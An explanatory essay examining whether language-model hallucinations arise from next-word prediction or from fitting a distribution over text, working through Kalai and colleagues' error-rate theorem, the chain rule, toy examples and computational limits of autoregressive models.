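# Do language models hallucinate because they predict the next word, or because they fit a distribution?

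## The autocomplete objection and the reply to it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently, but they also produce false statements that look just like their true ones. Researchers call these hallucinations. A popular explanation is that a language model is only an elaborate autocomplete, which picks each word because it tends to follow the words before it. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech have replied that the errors come from learning to match the statistics of human text from a limited sample, and that any program that does this will make them, whether or not it writes one word at a time.

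Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with an example. On 11 May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, who is not a celebrity. They asked it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, and nothing in the replies marked them as guesses. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. A date picked at random has a one in 365 chance of being right.

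### How a language model comes to write a date

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For instance, it may receive the name DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The text so far is the prefix, and the text that follows it is the completion. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they give each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. To generate text, the program picks a token, adds it to the prefix and repeats.

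Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Chatbots usually adjust the probabilities and then draw a token at random, and *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) traces the degree of hallucination to these adjustments. But the adjustments cannot fully explain why a model gets a birthday wrong. If the probabilities are nearly equal across 365 dates, the most probable date is almost as likely to be wrong as any other.

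The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust it to lower its cross-entropy loss, or log loss. This is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token with probability 1/2, 4.6 for one with probability 1/100, and infinite for one with probability 0.

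If the model has no information about a person's birthday, giving all 365 dates equal probability results in an average loss of 5.9. Putting 90 per cent on a single date and dividing the rest among the others raises the average to about 8.2. The loss therefore penalizes false confidence in the probabilities. But when the model has to answer a user's question, it may draw one date from that even spread, and the user sees only that date, with no sign that the other 364 were equally likely.

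Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, describes pretraining as guessing on a vast scale, where right guesses are rewarded and wrong ones go unpunished. This describes the outcome well but is loose about the mechanism, since pretraining does penalize wrong predictions, and does so heavily when they are confident. It doesn't penalize presenting a guess as fact, because in ordinary pretraining the model writes no answers of its own and only assigns probabilities to existing text.

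Statisticians call this sort of task density estimation, or fitting a distribution. Here it means choosing a model whose probabilities over whole texts match those of the source of the training data, and the result is called a base model. One sign of a good fit is calibration, which means that things the model gives a 30 per cent probability happen about 30 per cent of the time.

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, often with human feedback or reinforcement learning (training by reward). Post-training can encourage the model to abstain, for example by saying "I don't know", and this can make a large difference to how often it is wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1 per cent of the questions, got 24 per cent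 right and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent, got nearly the same share right (22 per cent) and got 26 per cent wrong. Both models write one token after another, so this alone cannot explain why the older one made about three times as many errors.

The blogger Garrin McGoldrick concludes that "next-token predictor" is the wrong description of a current model. Downes (2026) relays his comparison with chess in *"Next-token predictor" is the wrong mental model for LLMs*. One program predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. Another, which has also learned from its own games, chooses the move most likely to win. Both output a next move, but only the first is a predictor of moves in any useful sense. The comparison helps to separate the order in which a program produces its output from the goal for which its developers trained it, which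 the word "autocomplete" blurs together.

"Hallucination" here means a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact, so misspellings and invented details in a story the user asked for don't count. The term covers both falsehoods about the outside world, like the birthday, and statements that contradict the user's prompt. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in ten separate trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "two" or "three" each time, although there is only one.

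### Three claims inside the objection

People who call chatbots autocomplete make different complaints. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the technology, grants that chatbots are useful as "auto-complete on steroids" where occasional errors matter little, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). As an explanation of the errors, "autocomplete" conflates at least three claims. This section names them separately because evidence for one may not support the others.

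The *bad-prefix claim* is that the model's mistake is starting a sentence it lacks the information to finish truthfully. An ordinary autoregressive model cannot take back a token. Suppose it has written "Adam Kalai was born on". Nearly every natural completion is now a date, and if the model has no information about the date, the sentence will be either false or correct only by luck. A different opening would have been easy to finish truthfully.

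The *compounding claim* is that errors build up as a text gets longer. Each new token brings a small risk of error, and any error joins the prefix that later tokens build on. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a scholarly version, in which every prediction is fluent but the text as a whole still drifts from the facts, and the deviations persist roughly unchanged as the text goes on. The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes a much stronger claim, reported in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, that the chance of a fully correct answer shrinks exponentially with its length. His formula requires errors to be independent and, as Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, impossible to recover from.

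The *plausibility claim* is about the goal of training. Cross-entropy loss measures how much probability a model assigns to real text, and the formula has no term for truth. This is probably the version most people meet. The UF Business Library guide *Why Does AI Hallucinate?* puts it under the heading "Probability Over Truth", and Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* also starts from the prediction of likely words. The claim does not depend on the order of writing, since it would apply equally to a program that was trained on the same loss but composed a whole page at once.

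The birthday case fits the plausibility claim well and the other two rather badly. The replies were five characters long, which leaves little room for errors to accumulate. The model had not yet written anything that could commit it to a wrong answer, and the prefix was a request that explicitly allowed for the possibility that it didn't know. A defender of the bad-prefix claim could argue that asking for a day and a month pushed the model towards giving a date, and one example can't rule that out.

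### The reply

Kalai and colleagues answer that errors arise from fitting a model to the distribution of language, regardless of the order in which it generates words. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot learn from a finite sample which of many plausible statements about them are true. A well-fitted base model will therefore produce some false ones. The network's design can add further errors.

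The reply to the autocomplete objection is that any probability distribution over texts also gives probabilities for the completions of every prefix, and that there is a lower bound on the error rate that does not depend on next-word prediction. On this view, describing a language model as autocomplete matters no more than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. Kalai and Vempala had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that hallucinations about certain facts have a statistical cause, unrelated to the network's architecture or the quality of the data.

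In the 2025 paper, the comparison with human speakers holds only from a statistical point of view, "ignoring computation". Two models that assign exactly the same probabilities to texts will make the same errors at the same rate, however each generates its text. But two real networks, with limited computing power and different ways of generating text, may end up with different probabilities even after training on the same data. Any defence of the bad-prefix claim would have to rest on that possible difference.

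The later version of the argument, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), leaves out the passage on autocomplete and says that next-word pretraining itself creates a pressure towards hallucination. The conflict with the earlier version is mostly one of wording, though someone who reads only the later one could easily take it for the opposite view. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use "next-word prediction" to mean splitting the probability of a text into the probabilities of its words, each given the earlier ones, which works for any distribution over texts.

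The reply is an argument against the bad-prefix and compounding claims as explanations of where hallucinations come from, but it largely agrees with the plausibility claim. A diagram in the *Nature* paper labels next-word prediction "Optimizes plausibility, not correctness".

The remaining disagreement is about how much the plausibility claim explains. Plausibility and truth often coincide. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training data repeat those facts many times, and a model that perfectly matched an error-free source would state no falsehoods. Telling the model during training which statements are true would not be enough to prevent errors either. OpenAI illustrates this with photographs of pets. Given millions of photographs labeled "cat" or "dog", an algorithm can learn to tell the animals apart. If the labels are the pets' birthdays, even an advanced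 algorithm will make errors, because a photograph of a cat doesn't show when it was born. A training goal that rewarded truth could not supply a missing date. At most, it could lead the model to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable because models can abstain. A program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of language.

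### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

The most direct way to test the two explanations against each other is to change only the order in which a model writes. A diffusion language model starts from masked or noisy text and fills in many positions over several rounds, so it doesn't have to write the opening words of a sentence first. If bad prefixes are the main cause of hallucination, it should invent far fewer birthdays than an autoregressive model of similar size and training data. If the cause is fitting a distribution, it should invent about as many.

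According to the compounding claim, short answers should be mostly correct, and accuracy should fall as a text goes on. But a long text is more likely to contain an error than a short one even if its last sentence is as reliable as its first, because it contains more statements. A fair test has to compare the error rate per statement early and late in a text, for equally obscure facts.

Changing the training data would test the reply. In an idealized setting, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20 per cent of them. Errors should therefore fall when the data repeat a fact more often, even if the model writes in the same way, and they should persist even if every falsehood is removed from the data. The compounding claim gives no reason to expect repetition to reduce errors.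 The bad-prefix claim can explain this effect, though, because an opening leads to an error only when the model lacks the fact needed to finish it. Deciding between fitting and bad prefixes therefore also requires evidence about writing order.

Architecture matters when no setting of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) can reproduce the true distribution, which statisticians call misspecification. The letter count shows how a poor model can err even when the prompt contains all the information it needs. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the name letter by letter and found the single D. Assuming that the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's failure to a poor model for the task. R1's success is also a problem for the claim that errors compound, since R1 got the answer right by writing more.

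False references to books and articles are harder to explain by counting rare facts. Authors advertise their publications, so most titles should appear many times in the training data, and errors should be few. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suspect the cause is the way a neural network stores such facts, which is less reliable than a database of titles.

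## Every distribution over text is also an autocomplete system

The reply to the autocomplete objection rests on the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the earlier ones. Any program that assigns probabilities to whole texts therefore also assigns them to next words, even if its designers never thought about next words. Applying this rule to the errors of real models takes further assumptions, and the least plausible is that computation is unlimited.

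### From whole texts to next words

Take any distribution over complete texts. The probability of a prefix is the total probability of all the texts that begin with it. Dividing the probability of a longer prefix by that of a shorter one gives the probability of the next token:

*p*(token | prefix) = *p*(prefix followed by token) / *p*(prefix)

If we multiply these fractions along a text, each numerator cancels the next denominator, and only the probability of the whole text remains. For a text of *n* tokens, the last of which marks the end, the chain rule is:

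*p*(*w*₁ *w*₂ … *w*ₙ) = *p*(*w*₁) × *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × *p*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

A program can therefore draw a whole text in one step, or draw it one token at a time, each given the tokens before it, until it draws the end marker. Both methods produce any given text with the same probability, so they also produce the same share of texts that contain a falsehood.

Kalai and colleagues make this point in a footnote to their 2025 preprint, but only for prefixes with a probability above zero. Kalai and Vempala had earlier stated it in logarithms. They called it a "mathematically trivial equivalence" with a profound implication, that any language model can either predict text or generate it.

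Autocomplete and text generation have different standards of success. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were good. With good probabilities for sentences like this, a phone keyboard can suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna", and the user picks the right one. If a program generates such sentences from the same probabilities, most of them will be false.

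### Ada and Bo

A small example shows why the order of writing makes no difference here. Suppose that a model can write only four sentences:

| Sentence | Probability | True or false |
|---|---|---|
| Ada was born in May | 0.4 | true |
| Ada was born in June | 0.1 | false |
| Bo was born in March | 0.2 | true |
| Bo was born in July | 0.3 | false |

If the model draws whole sentences, it writes a false one 0.1 + 0.3 = 40 per cent of the time.

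If the model writes from left to right, it first picks a name, each with probability 0.5. After "Ada was born in", the probability of May is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and that of June is 0.2. After "Bo was born in", the probability of March is 0.4 and that of July is 0.6. The error rate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6, which is again 40 per cent.

If it writes backwards, it picks the month first. Each month goes with only one name, so the rest of the sentence is then certain. The sentence is false if the month is June or July, which happens 40 per cent of the time.

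The order in which a model writes a sentence determines which word looks like the mistake, but doesn't affect how many sentences are false. The bad-prefix claim is right that "Bo" is a worse start than "Ada" when the model writes forwards, since it leads to an error 60 per cent of the time instead of 20. But when the same model writes backwards, the name comes last and "July" is the start that leads to an error.

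If the model never started with "Bo", it would write only about Ada, and its error rate would fall to 20 per cent. This would be better for readers, but the model would no longer fit the data. The loss measures how poorly it would fit.

Taking the negative logarithm turns the chain rule's product into a sum, so the log loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. For "Ada was born in May", the model's loss is 0.69 for "Ada", zero for the three words that are certain to follow, and 0.22 for "May". The total is 0.92, which is also −log 0.4, the loss on the whole sentence. Dividing the total loss on a body of text by its number of tokens doesn't change which model has the lowest loss.

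Suppose that real sentences of this kind are all true, and that half are about Ada and half about Bo. The original model has an average loss of 1.26 per sentence. A model that never starts with "Bo" gives zero probability to half of the real sentences, so its loss is infinite. If it starts with "Bo" 1 per cent of the time, its loss is 2.88 and its error rate is 20.4 per cent. Training on cross-entropy loss would push this model back towards mentioning Bo as often as the real sentences do, and its error rate would rise again. Avoiding Bo also doesn't help when a user asks when Bo was born, because the name is already in the prefix. The model must then either guess, with a 60 per cent chance of error, or abstain.

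Kalai and Vempala argue that, from a statistical perspective, training on one token at a time does not cause hallucination, because the loss on a document is the sum of its next-token losses and the two objectives are therefore the same. They allow that transformers, the networks behind most current models, may start sentences that they cannot finish factually because of computational limits.

Next-token training can in principle remove long-range faults in a model's text, even though the model predicts only one token at a time. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, has such faults. Its text is plausible three words at a time but incoherent over longer stretches. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers tests that detect some fixed property of real text, and shows that if such a test can tell a model's output from the training text,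 the model's next-token loss can be lowered. A test for truth would not help in the same way, because the loss does not depend on facts that are missing from the data.

### Conditions on the argument

A single distribution gives a passage the same probability whether it is computed forwards or backwards. Two networks trained on the same text, one to write forwards and one to write backwards, may give the passage different probabilities, because each learns only an approximation.

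There is also no quick way to compute a forward model's backward probabilities, although they exist. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text ends in the word "love". An autoregressive model would have to add up the probabilities of all texts with that ending. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁴² such texts of just ten tokens, which is far too many to add up.

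Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) point out in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that even a full set of next-token probabilities can fail to define a distribution over finite texts, because the model may never stop writing. For instance, if the chance of stopping is 1/4 after the first token, 1/9 after the second, 1/16 after the third and so on, the text goes on forever half of the time. This is a minor problem in practice because all training texts end, so training encourages models to stop.

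Another condition is that the program draws tokens at the model's own probabilities. Chatbots often sharpen these probabilities, with greedy decoding as an extreme case, and the order of writing then starts to matter. Suppose the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, a common adjustment known as a temperature of one half. If the Ada and Bo model writes forwards, the names stay equally likely, but June's share after "Ada" falls to 6 per cent and July's share after "Bo" rises to 69 per cent, which gives an error rate of 37.6 per cent. If it writes backwards, the error rate is 33.3 per cent.

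Blocking unwanted words has a similar effect. If a developer forbids "July" and the model writes forwards, every sentence about Bo ends in "March", and 10 per cent of all sentences are false. Deleting "Bo was born in July" from the table and rescaling the other three probabilities makes 14.3 per cent false instead. The second procedure conditions exactly on the absence of "July", but it isn't always practical. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that exact conditioning on a property of the complete text can be computationally hard even when each next-token probability is easy to compute.

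The footnote also covers only prefixes with probability above zero. For any other prefix, the formula for the next token divides zero by zero, so the distribution doesn't define any completions. Kalai and Vempala mention the made-up prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which may have no factual completion. An error-free source of text would never contain it. A real model still completes it, because the last step of a typical network gives every possible token a probability above zero.

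After a prompt that the source never produces, the model's output depends on how the network generalizes, because fitting the source distribution doesn't directly constrain it. This also applies to text that follows a false sentence. If "Bo was born in July" is false, an error-free source never produces it, so the source defines no correct continuation. In their theorems, Kalai and colleagues assume that users' prompts follow the same distribution as the prompts in the training data. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect even higher error rates when it doesn't hold.

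### The cost of the next word

The preprint's argument also holds only when "ignoring computation". The chain rule guarantees that next-token probabilities exist, but a program has to compute them, and for some texts this is far harder than producing the text in another order.

A program can easily write two random prime numbers followed by their product, such as 53, 71, 3763. *Theoretical limitations of autoregressive models* (Gabriel Wu, 2023) explains how to write even a long random prime one digit at a time. Before each digit, the program tries random completions of the digits so far until it finds a prime, then writes that prime's next digit. It can throw the rest away and start again for the following digit. Once it has written both primes, it multiplies them and writes the product.

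If the order is reversed, the program has to write 3763 first and then 53 and 71. If it has access only to the text it has already written, it must factor 3763 to find the two primes. The security of widely used encryption depends on factoring being infeasible for numbers hundreds of digits long. A program that could write such texts correctly with numbers that long could break this encryption, because anyone could give it a product as the prefix and read off the factors.

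With unlimited computation, both orders would have the same total loss. A realistic program that writes the product first will do badly on the factors. If it never abstains, it will hallucinate two numbers that look right but are wrong. The bad-prefix claim is correct about this case, because the program has started a sentence that it cannot finish correctly, and a different order would have avoided the error.

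Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) generalize the example into a theorem in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*. The theorem concerns one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If a program of reasonable size must write the function's output before its input, and keeps no private notes, its log loss exceeds the best possible by more than log₂ *n* bits, where *n* is the input's length in bits. This holds even if the designers know the target distribution perfectly, so more training data would not help.

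Private memory helps if there is enough of it. A program that privately chooses the primes beforehand can easily write their product first. Arnon and colleagues show that a program with *k* bits of memory has a memoryless equivalent that is roughly 2ᵏ times as large. A few bits therefore add little, but enough memory to hold both primes makes this feasible. Letting the program insert text anywhere also works, because it can write the factors and then put the product in front of them.

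Lin and colleagues had found a more severe limit in 2021. They constructed texts that each contain a logical formula followed by true-or-false settings of its variables that satisfy it. A program can check a finished text quickly by plugging in the settings. But to write the first setting, a model has to determine whether any solution begins with that setting, which is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. The result assumes that these problems have no efficient solution even with a moderate amount of precomputed help, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

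Under this assumption, no efficient autoregressive model of moderate size can give nonzero probability to all the correct texts and no others. If a model gives some probability to every correct text, it must also rank some incorrect text at least as high as a correct one. Approximating the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor is just as hard. These limits hold regardless of how much data or computation is used in training.

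*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) has a result that applies more directly to filtering out errors. Suppose an efficient autoregressive model generates texts, and a quick yes-or-no check is used to discard the finished texts that fail. The remaining texts still have a valid distribution. But if P ≠ NP, in some cases no efficient autoregressive model can reproduce that distribution, or even give nonzero probability to exactly the same set of texts. In those cases, checking finished texts achieves something that tuning an efficient model's next-token probabilities cannot.

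Later work describes the texts that autoregressive models can handle efficiently. According to Arnon and colleagues, *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows that efficient models with computable next-token probabilities are equivalent, to within two bits, to a certain kind of efficient data compression. The paper's construction computes each next-token probability from one consistent distribution over complete texts. An earlier method compared the compressed lengths of partial texts, which risked adding a constant error at every token. So even among programs that write one token at a time, it matters whether the probabilities come from a single, consistent distribution over complete texts.

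It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary hallucinations. In *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, Du, Mei and Eisner (2023) call the hard distributions artificial (Eisner also co-wrote the 2021 paper), but they think natural language may have a milder form of the problem. People speak to achieve something, so their next word may be hard to predict without working out where the sentence is going.

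Du and colleagues built a network that samples and processes several possible continuations before it chooses each token. On logical formulas, a four-layer version matched the loss of an ordinary five-layer network (0.476 per token), while an ordinary four-layer network had a loss of 0.486. But on some other tasks, the benefit seemed to come from the extra computation, and the network made little use of the continuations.

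Looking ahead does not help a model that lacks a fact it cannot calculate, such as an obscure person's birthday. Computation matters when the answer follows from information the model already has, as with counting the letters in DEEPSEEK. Even then, the order of writing does not always cause the error. Kalai and colleagues consider a user who asks a model to decrypt a message. No efficient program can do this, whether it writes forwards, backwards or all at once, so the only safe reply is to abstain.

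Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 avoid many of the limits on writing order, because the steps they write before the answer give them the memory that a plain autoregressive model lacks. In the example with the primes, the model could choose 53 and 71 in these steps and then write 3763 first in its answer. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that even very simple next-token predictors, when trained on suitable intermediate steps, can approximate anything that a computer can calculate efficiently. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden text after the answer adds no power, so the steps have to come before it.

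### Models that score whole texts

Some critics of autoregressive models favour a design that judges a text as a whole. An energy-based model gives every complete text *x* a number *E*(*x*), its energy, and texts with a low energy are more probable. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, write the probability as

*p*(*x*) = exp(−*E*(*x*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of exp(−*E*) over all possible texts and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nothing in this formula refers to next words. But it defines a distribution, so the chain rule applies to it. The probability of the next token is the sum of exp(−*E*) over all texts that begin with the longer prefix, divided by the same sum for the shorter prefix. *Z* cancels out.

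In the Ada and Bo example, an energy-based model might give the four sentences weights exp(−*E*) of 4, 1, 2 and 3. The sentences about Ada have 5 of the total weight of 10, so the first word is "Ada" with probability 5/10, and "May" then has probability 4/5. These match the forward model's probabilities, so the error rate is still 40 per cent. The conversion also works in the other direction, because the negative logarithms of an autoregressive model's token probabilities add up to an energy. So replacing autoregressive models with energy-based ones would not by itself prevent invented birthdays if developers trained them to match the same text.

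In practice, energy-based models are slow to generate from and hard to train, because finding their next-token probabilities usually means summing over an astronomical number of texts. But they can represent distributions that efficient autoregressive models cannot, including those Lin and colleagues built from logical formulas. When Lin and colleagues trained purely energy-based models on ordinary text, the models predicted it worse than comparable autoregressive models did. A hybrid, in which an energy function adjusted the probabilities of an autoregressive model, did slightly but significantly better than the autoregressive model on all three sets of text.

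### The comparison with human speech

The preprint's comparison with human speakers is a sound warning against judging a process by the order of its output. A person's speech also has next-word probabilities, however much thought went into it. If someone plans a joke around its last line, the early words reflect the ending, and a model that matched the person's speech perfectly would reproduce that pattern.

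It is a weaker guide to how people and programs avoid errors. A speaker has private thoughts that the listener cannot infer from the words so far. For example, someone who has picked two primes in their head can announce their product before naming them. The plain autoregressive programs that Arnon and colleagues study keep no such hidden information, because everything that carries over from one token to the next depends only on the prompt and the text already written. People probably don't plan exhaustively, since they speak in real time, but Du and colleagues suggest that they look ahead to a limited extent.

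People can also revise. Kalai and Vempala qualify their equivalence by noting that one can print a book in order, in a single pass, even though writing it generally takes many iterations. In conversation, a speaker who has said "Bo was born in" can break off and admit to not knowing the month. The chain rule allows a language model to do the same, since "actually never mind, I have no idea" is a possible completion. Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to write this if its training data contain no such retractions. Published text rarely contains them, because authors remove their false starts before publishing. A model that fits finished text therefore learns little about how to back out of a sentence. This results from the choice of data, so a model that produced whole pages at once would learn equally little about it.

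### From the preprint to *Nature*

The preprint's "Not merely autocomplete" paragraph, including its comparison with speakers and its footnote on completions, does not appear in the main text or Methods section of the *Nature* article. Kalai and colleagues instead use the language of autocomplete freely. The section titled "Hallucination from next-word pretraining" describes pretraining as fitting a probability model to text "as in autocomplete systems".

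The preprint uses the phrase "Adam Kalai was born on" to illustrate a tempting explanation that Kalai and colleagues reject, in which a poorly chosen prefix causes the hallucination. The *Nature* version adds the middle name and uses the phrase to illustrate their own explanation. They write that an autocomplete system with ideal training data should spell correctly, but may still make up a date for this sentence if the birthday is missing from the data.

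Nothing in the mathematics suggests a change of view between the two versions. In both, the main theorem concerns a probability distribution over a set of whole texts, and the bound on the error rate is the same inequality, which has no term for tokens or their order. Both versions also define the training loss on whole texts. The *Nature* article's definition of next-word prediction fits every distribution over text, so the theorem would support the article's claim about pretraining equally well if "next-word" were deleted.

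The newer wording has the advantage of describing how developers train these models, but many readers will miss the definition that separates it from the popular objection, because that definition is in the Methods section. The article also drops the phrase "ignoring computation", a caveat that the equivalence between whole texts and next words is not a safe guide to real programs when computation matters.

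## Why fitting a distribution produces errors

A language model can avoid errors entirely by answering "I don't know" to everything, by repeating a document from an error-free training set, or by matching the true distribution of error-free text exactly. Anyone proving that pretraining leads to errors has to explain why these models are not counterexamples.

Kalai and colleagues answer that constant abstention and constant repetition are bad fits. Both give zero probability to true sentences missing from the training data, which makes their log loss infinite. Matching the distribution exactly would take an impractical amount of training data, so their theorem concerns models that fit it fairly well after training on a limited sample. The theorem relates the errors such a model writes to its mistakes in a simpler task, telling valid texts from false ones.

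### The "Is it valid?" test

The theorem starts from a finite set of plausible texts, divided into the valid texts *V* and the errors *E*, where |V| and |E| are the number of texts in each. The training data comes from a distribution *p*, which gives probability only to valid texts. The model has a distribution *p̂*, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that *p̂* gives to *E*.

Now imagine a test in which a coin flip decides where each item comes from. On heads, the item is a text drawn from *p*, so it is valid. On tails, it is an error picked uniformly at random from *E*. The task is to say which items are valid.

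Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test without being trained as one. The classifier labels a text "valid" if the model gives the whole text a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. Since 1/|E| is the chance of picking any particular error at random, a text is labeled valid when the model is more likely to write it than a random pick is to land on any given error. The share of texts the classifier labels wrongly is called errᵢᵢᵥ, short for "Is-It-Valid". Coin flipping would mislabel half of them.

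The theorem is:

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ = |*p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|, measures one kind of misfit, where *A* is the set of texts above the threshold. It is the difference between how often the model and the source produce texts in *A*. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, because it compares the two at only one threshold. It can be estimated by sampling texts from both and counting how many fall in *A*. Cross-entropy training tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

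### The proof

The classifier can accept an error or reject a valid text. The proof shows that either mistake implies about twice as much false output from the model.

An accepted error lies above the threshold, so the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|. In the test, the same error comes up with probability 1/(2|E|), because only half of the items are errors. Every accepted error therefore adds more than twice as much to err as to errᵢᵢᵥ.

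Suppose that rejected valid texts make up 10 per cent of the test, and let *B* be the set of all texts at or below the threshold. Only half of the test comes from the source, so texts in *B* make up 20 per cent of the source's output. The model must then write texts from *B* with probability at least 20 per cent − δ. Each valid text in *B* has a probability of at most 1/|E| under the model, and there are at most |V| of them, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest of what the model writes from *B* is false, and makes up at least 20 per cent − |V|/|E| − δ of its output. Adding the accepted errors gives the theorem.

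Every step of the proof adds up the probabilities of whole texts, so the proof doesn't depend on the order in which the model writes the words. The fit to the data matters in the step that requires the model to write low-probability texts about as often as the source does. A model that fits badly there can have an error rate below the bound.

But the theorem gives only a minimum error rate. The model's actual rate can be well above it if a bad opening or a weak network causes further errors.

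### One unknown birthday

Suppose the training data do not give a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all. It is right about every error and wrong about every valid item, so errᵢᵢᵥ = 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ = 0.

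The bound is then 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. These differ by less than one part in 100,000.

Other models of the same person's birthday give different results:

| Model | Actual error rate | errᵢᵢᵥ | δ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over 365 dates | 99.7% | 50% | 0 | 99.7% |
| All probability on the correct date | 0% | 0% | 0 | none |
| 90% on one wrong date, the rest spread evenly | 99.97% | 50.1% | 0.9 | 10% |
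| Always "I don't know", though the source gives the date | 0% | 50% | 1 | none |

A model that has memorized the date passes the test and makes no errors. The abstaining model also makes no errors, but its δ is as large as possible because it always writes a response that the source never uses.

The overconfident model also has a large δ, and it is wrong nearly every time. So a model must fit the data poorly to avoid errors about facts it cannot know, but a poor fit doesn't prevent errors by itself. The model has to depart from the data in a way that reduces errors, such as by abstaining.

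The bound is also useful only when falsehoods greatly outnumber truths. The example of Ada and Bo has two true sentences and two false ones, so |V|/|E| = 1 and the lower bound is zero, even though the model's error rate was 40 per cent.

### Longer texts, different wordings and dirty data

Several of the theorem's assumptions are for simplicity. It assumes a finite set of texts, which is true whenever their length is limited. Kalai and colleagues also show that the theorem still holds with nonsense included, where nonsense counts as an error if the model writes it but never appears in the test.

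Picking the test's errors uniformly at random has a more serious drawback, which is that the bound can become very weak when a text contains more than one fact. The proof still holds whichever errors the model tends to make, even if they don't resemble the random ones.

Suppose each text gives the birthdays of two people, and the model has learned only the first. There are 365 × 365 = 133,225 possible texts, and only one is valid. The model assigns a probability of 1/365 to each of the 365 texts with the right first date, far above the threshold of 1/133,224. The classifier wrongly accepts 364 of them, but a randomly chosen invalid text is rarely one of these, so errᵢᵢᵥ is only 0.14 per cent. The lower bound falls to 0.27 per cent, although 99.7 per cent of the model's texts still contain a wrong date.

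Kalai and colleagues suggest extending their analysis to open-ended writing, such as a biography, by counting a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. The theorem still holds under this definition, but as the example of the two birthdays shows, we may learn almost nothing from it about the actual error rate. The theorem is more informative when applied to one fact at a time.

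Different wordings cause a similar problem. Suppose there are two ways to state a birthday, and both the source and the model use one of them 90 per cent of the time. With 364 wrong dates in two wordings each, the threshold is 1/728. For an unknown birthday, the model gives each date in the common wording a probability of 0.9/365, which is above the threshold. The classifier therefore accepts all 365 dates in that wording, rejects all of them in the other, and misclassifies 30 per cent of the test examples. The lower bound drops from 99.7 per cent to about 60 per cent, even though the model is still equally likely to give any of the 365 dates. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when a fact has several wordings, but their bound becomes weaker.

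Adding up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning solves this. Kalai and Vempala defined calibration this way in 2024, over pieces of information instead of tokens. They note that old trigram models are naturally calibrated on tokens but write mostly gibberish, so calibration on tokens reveals little about facts.

The version of the theorem for prompts replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. If the prompts include even one yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, this ratio is at least 1 and the bound is useless for the whole set. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for questions with few possible answers.

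Real training data also contain falsehoods, which base models can copy. Kalai and colleagues expect this to raise error rates but don't prove it formally. Their argument still holds with a small change. If 5 per cent of the source's text is false and the test takes its valid items from the other 95 per cent, the same steps give a bound in which 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ is multiplied by 0.95.

### Facts that appear only once

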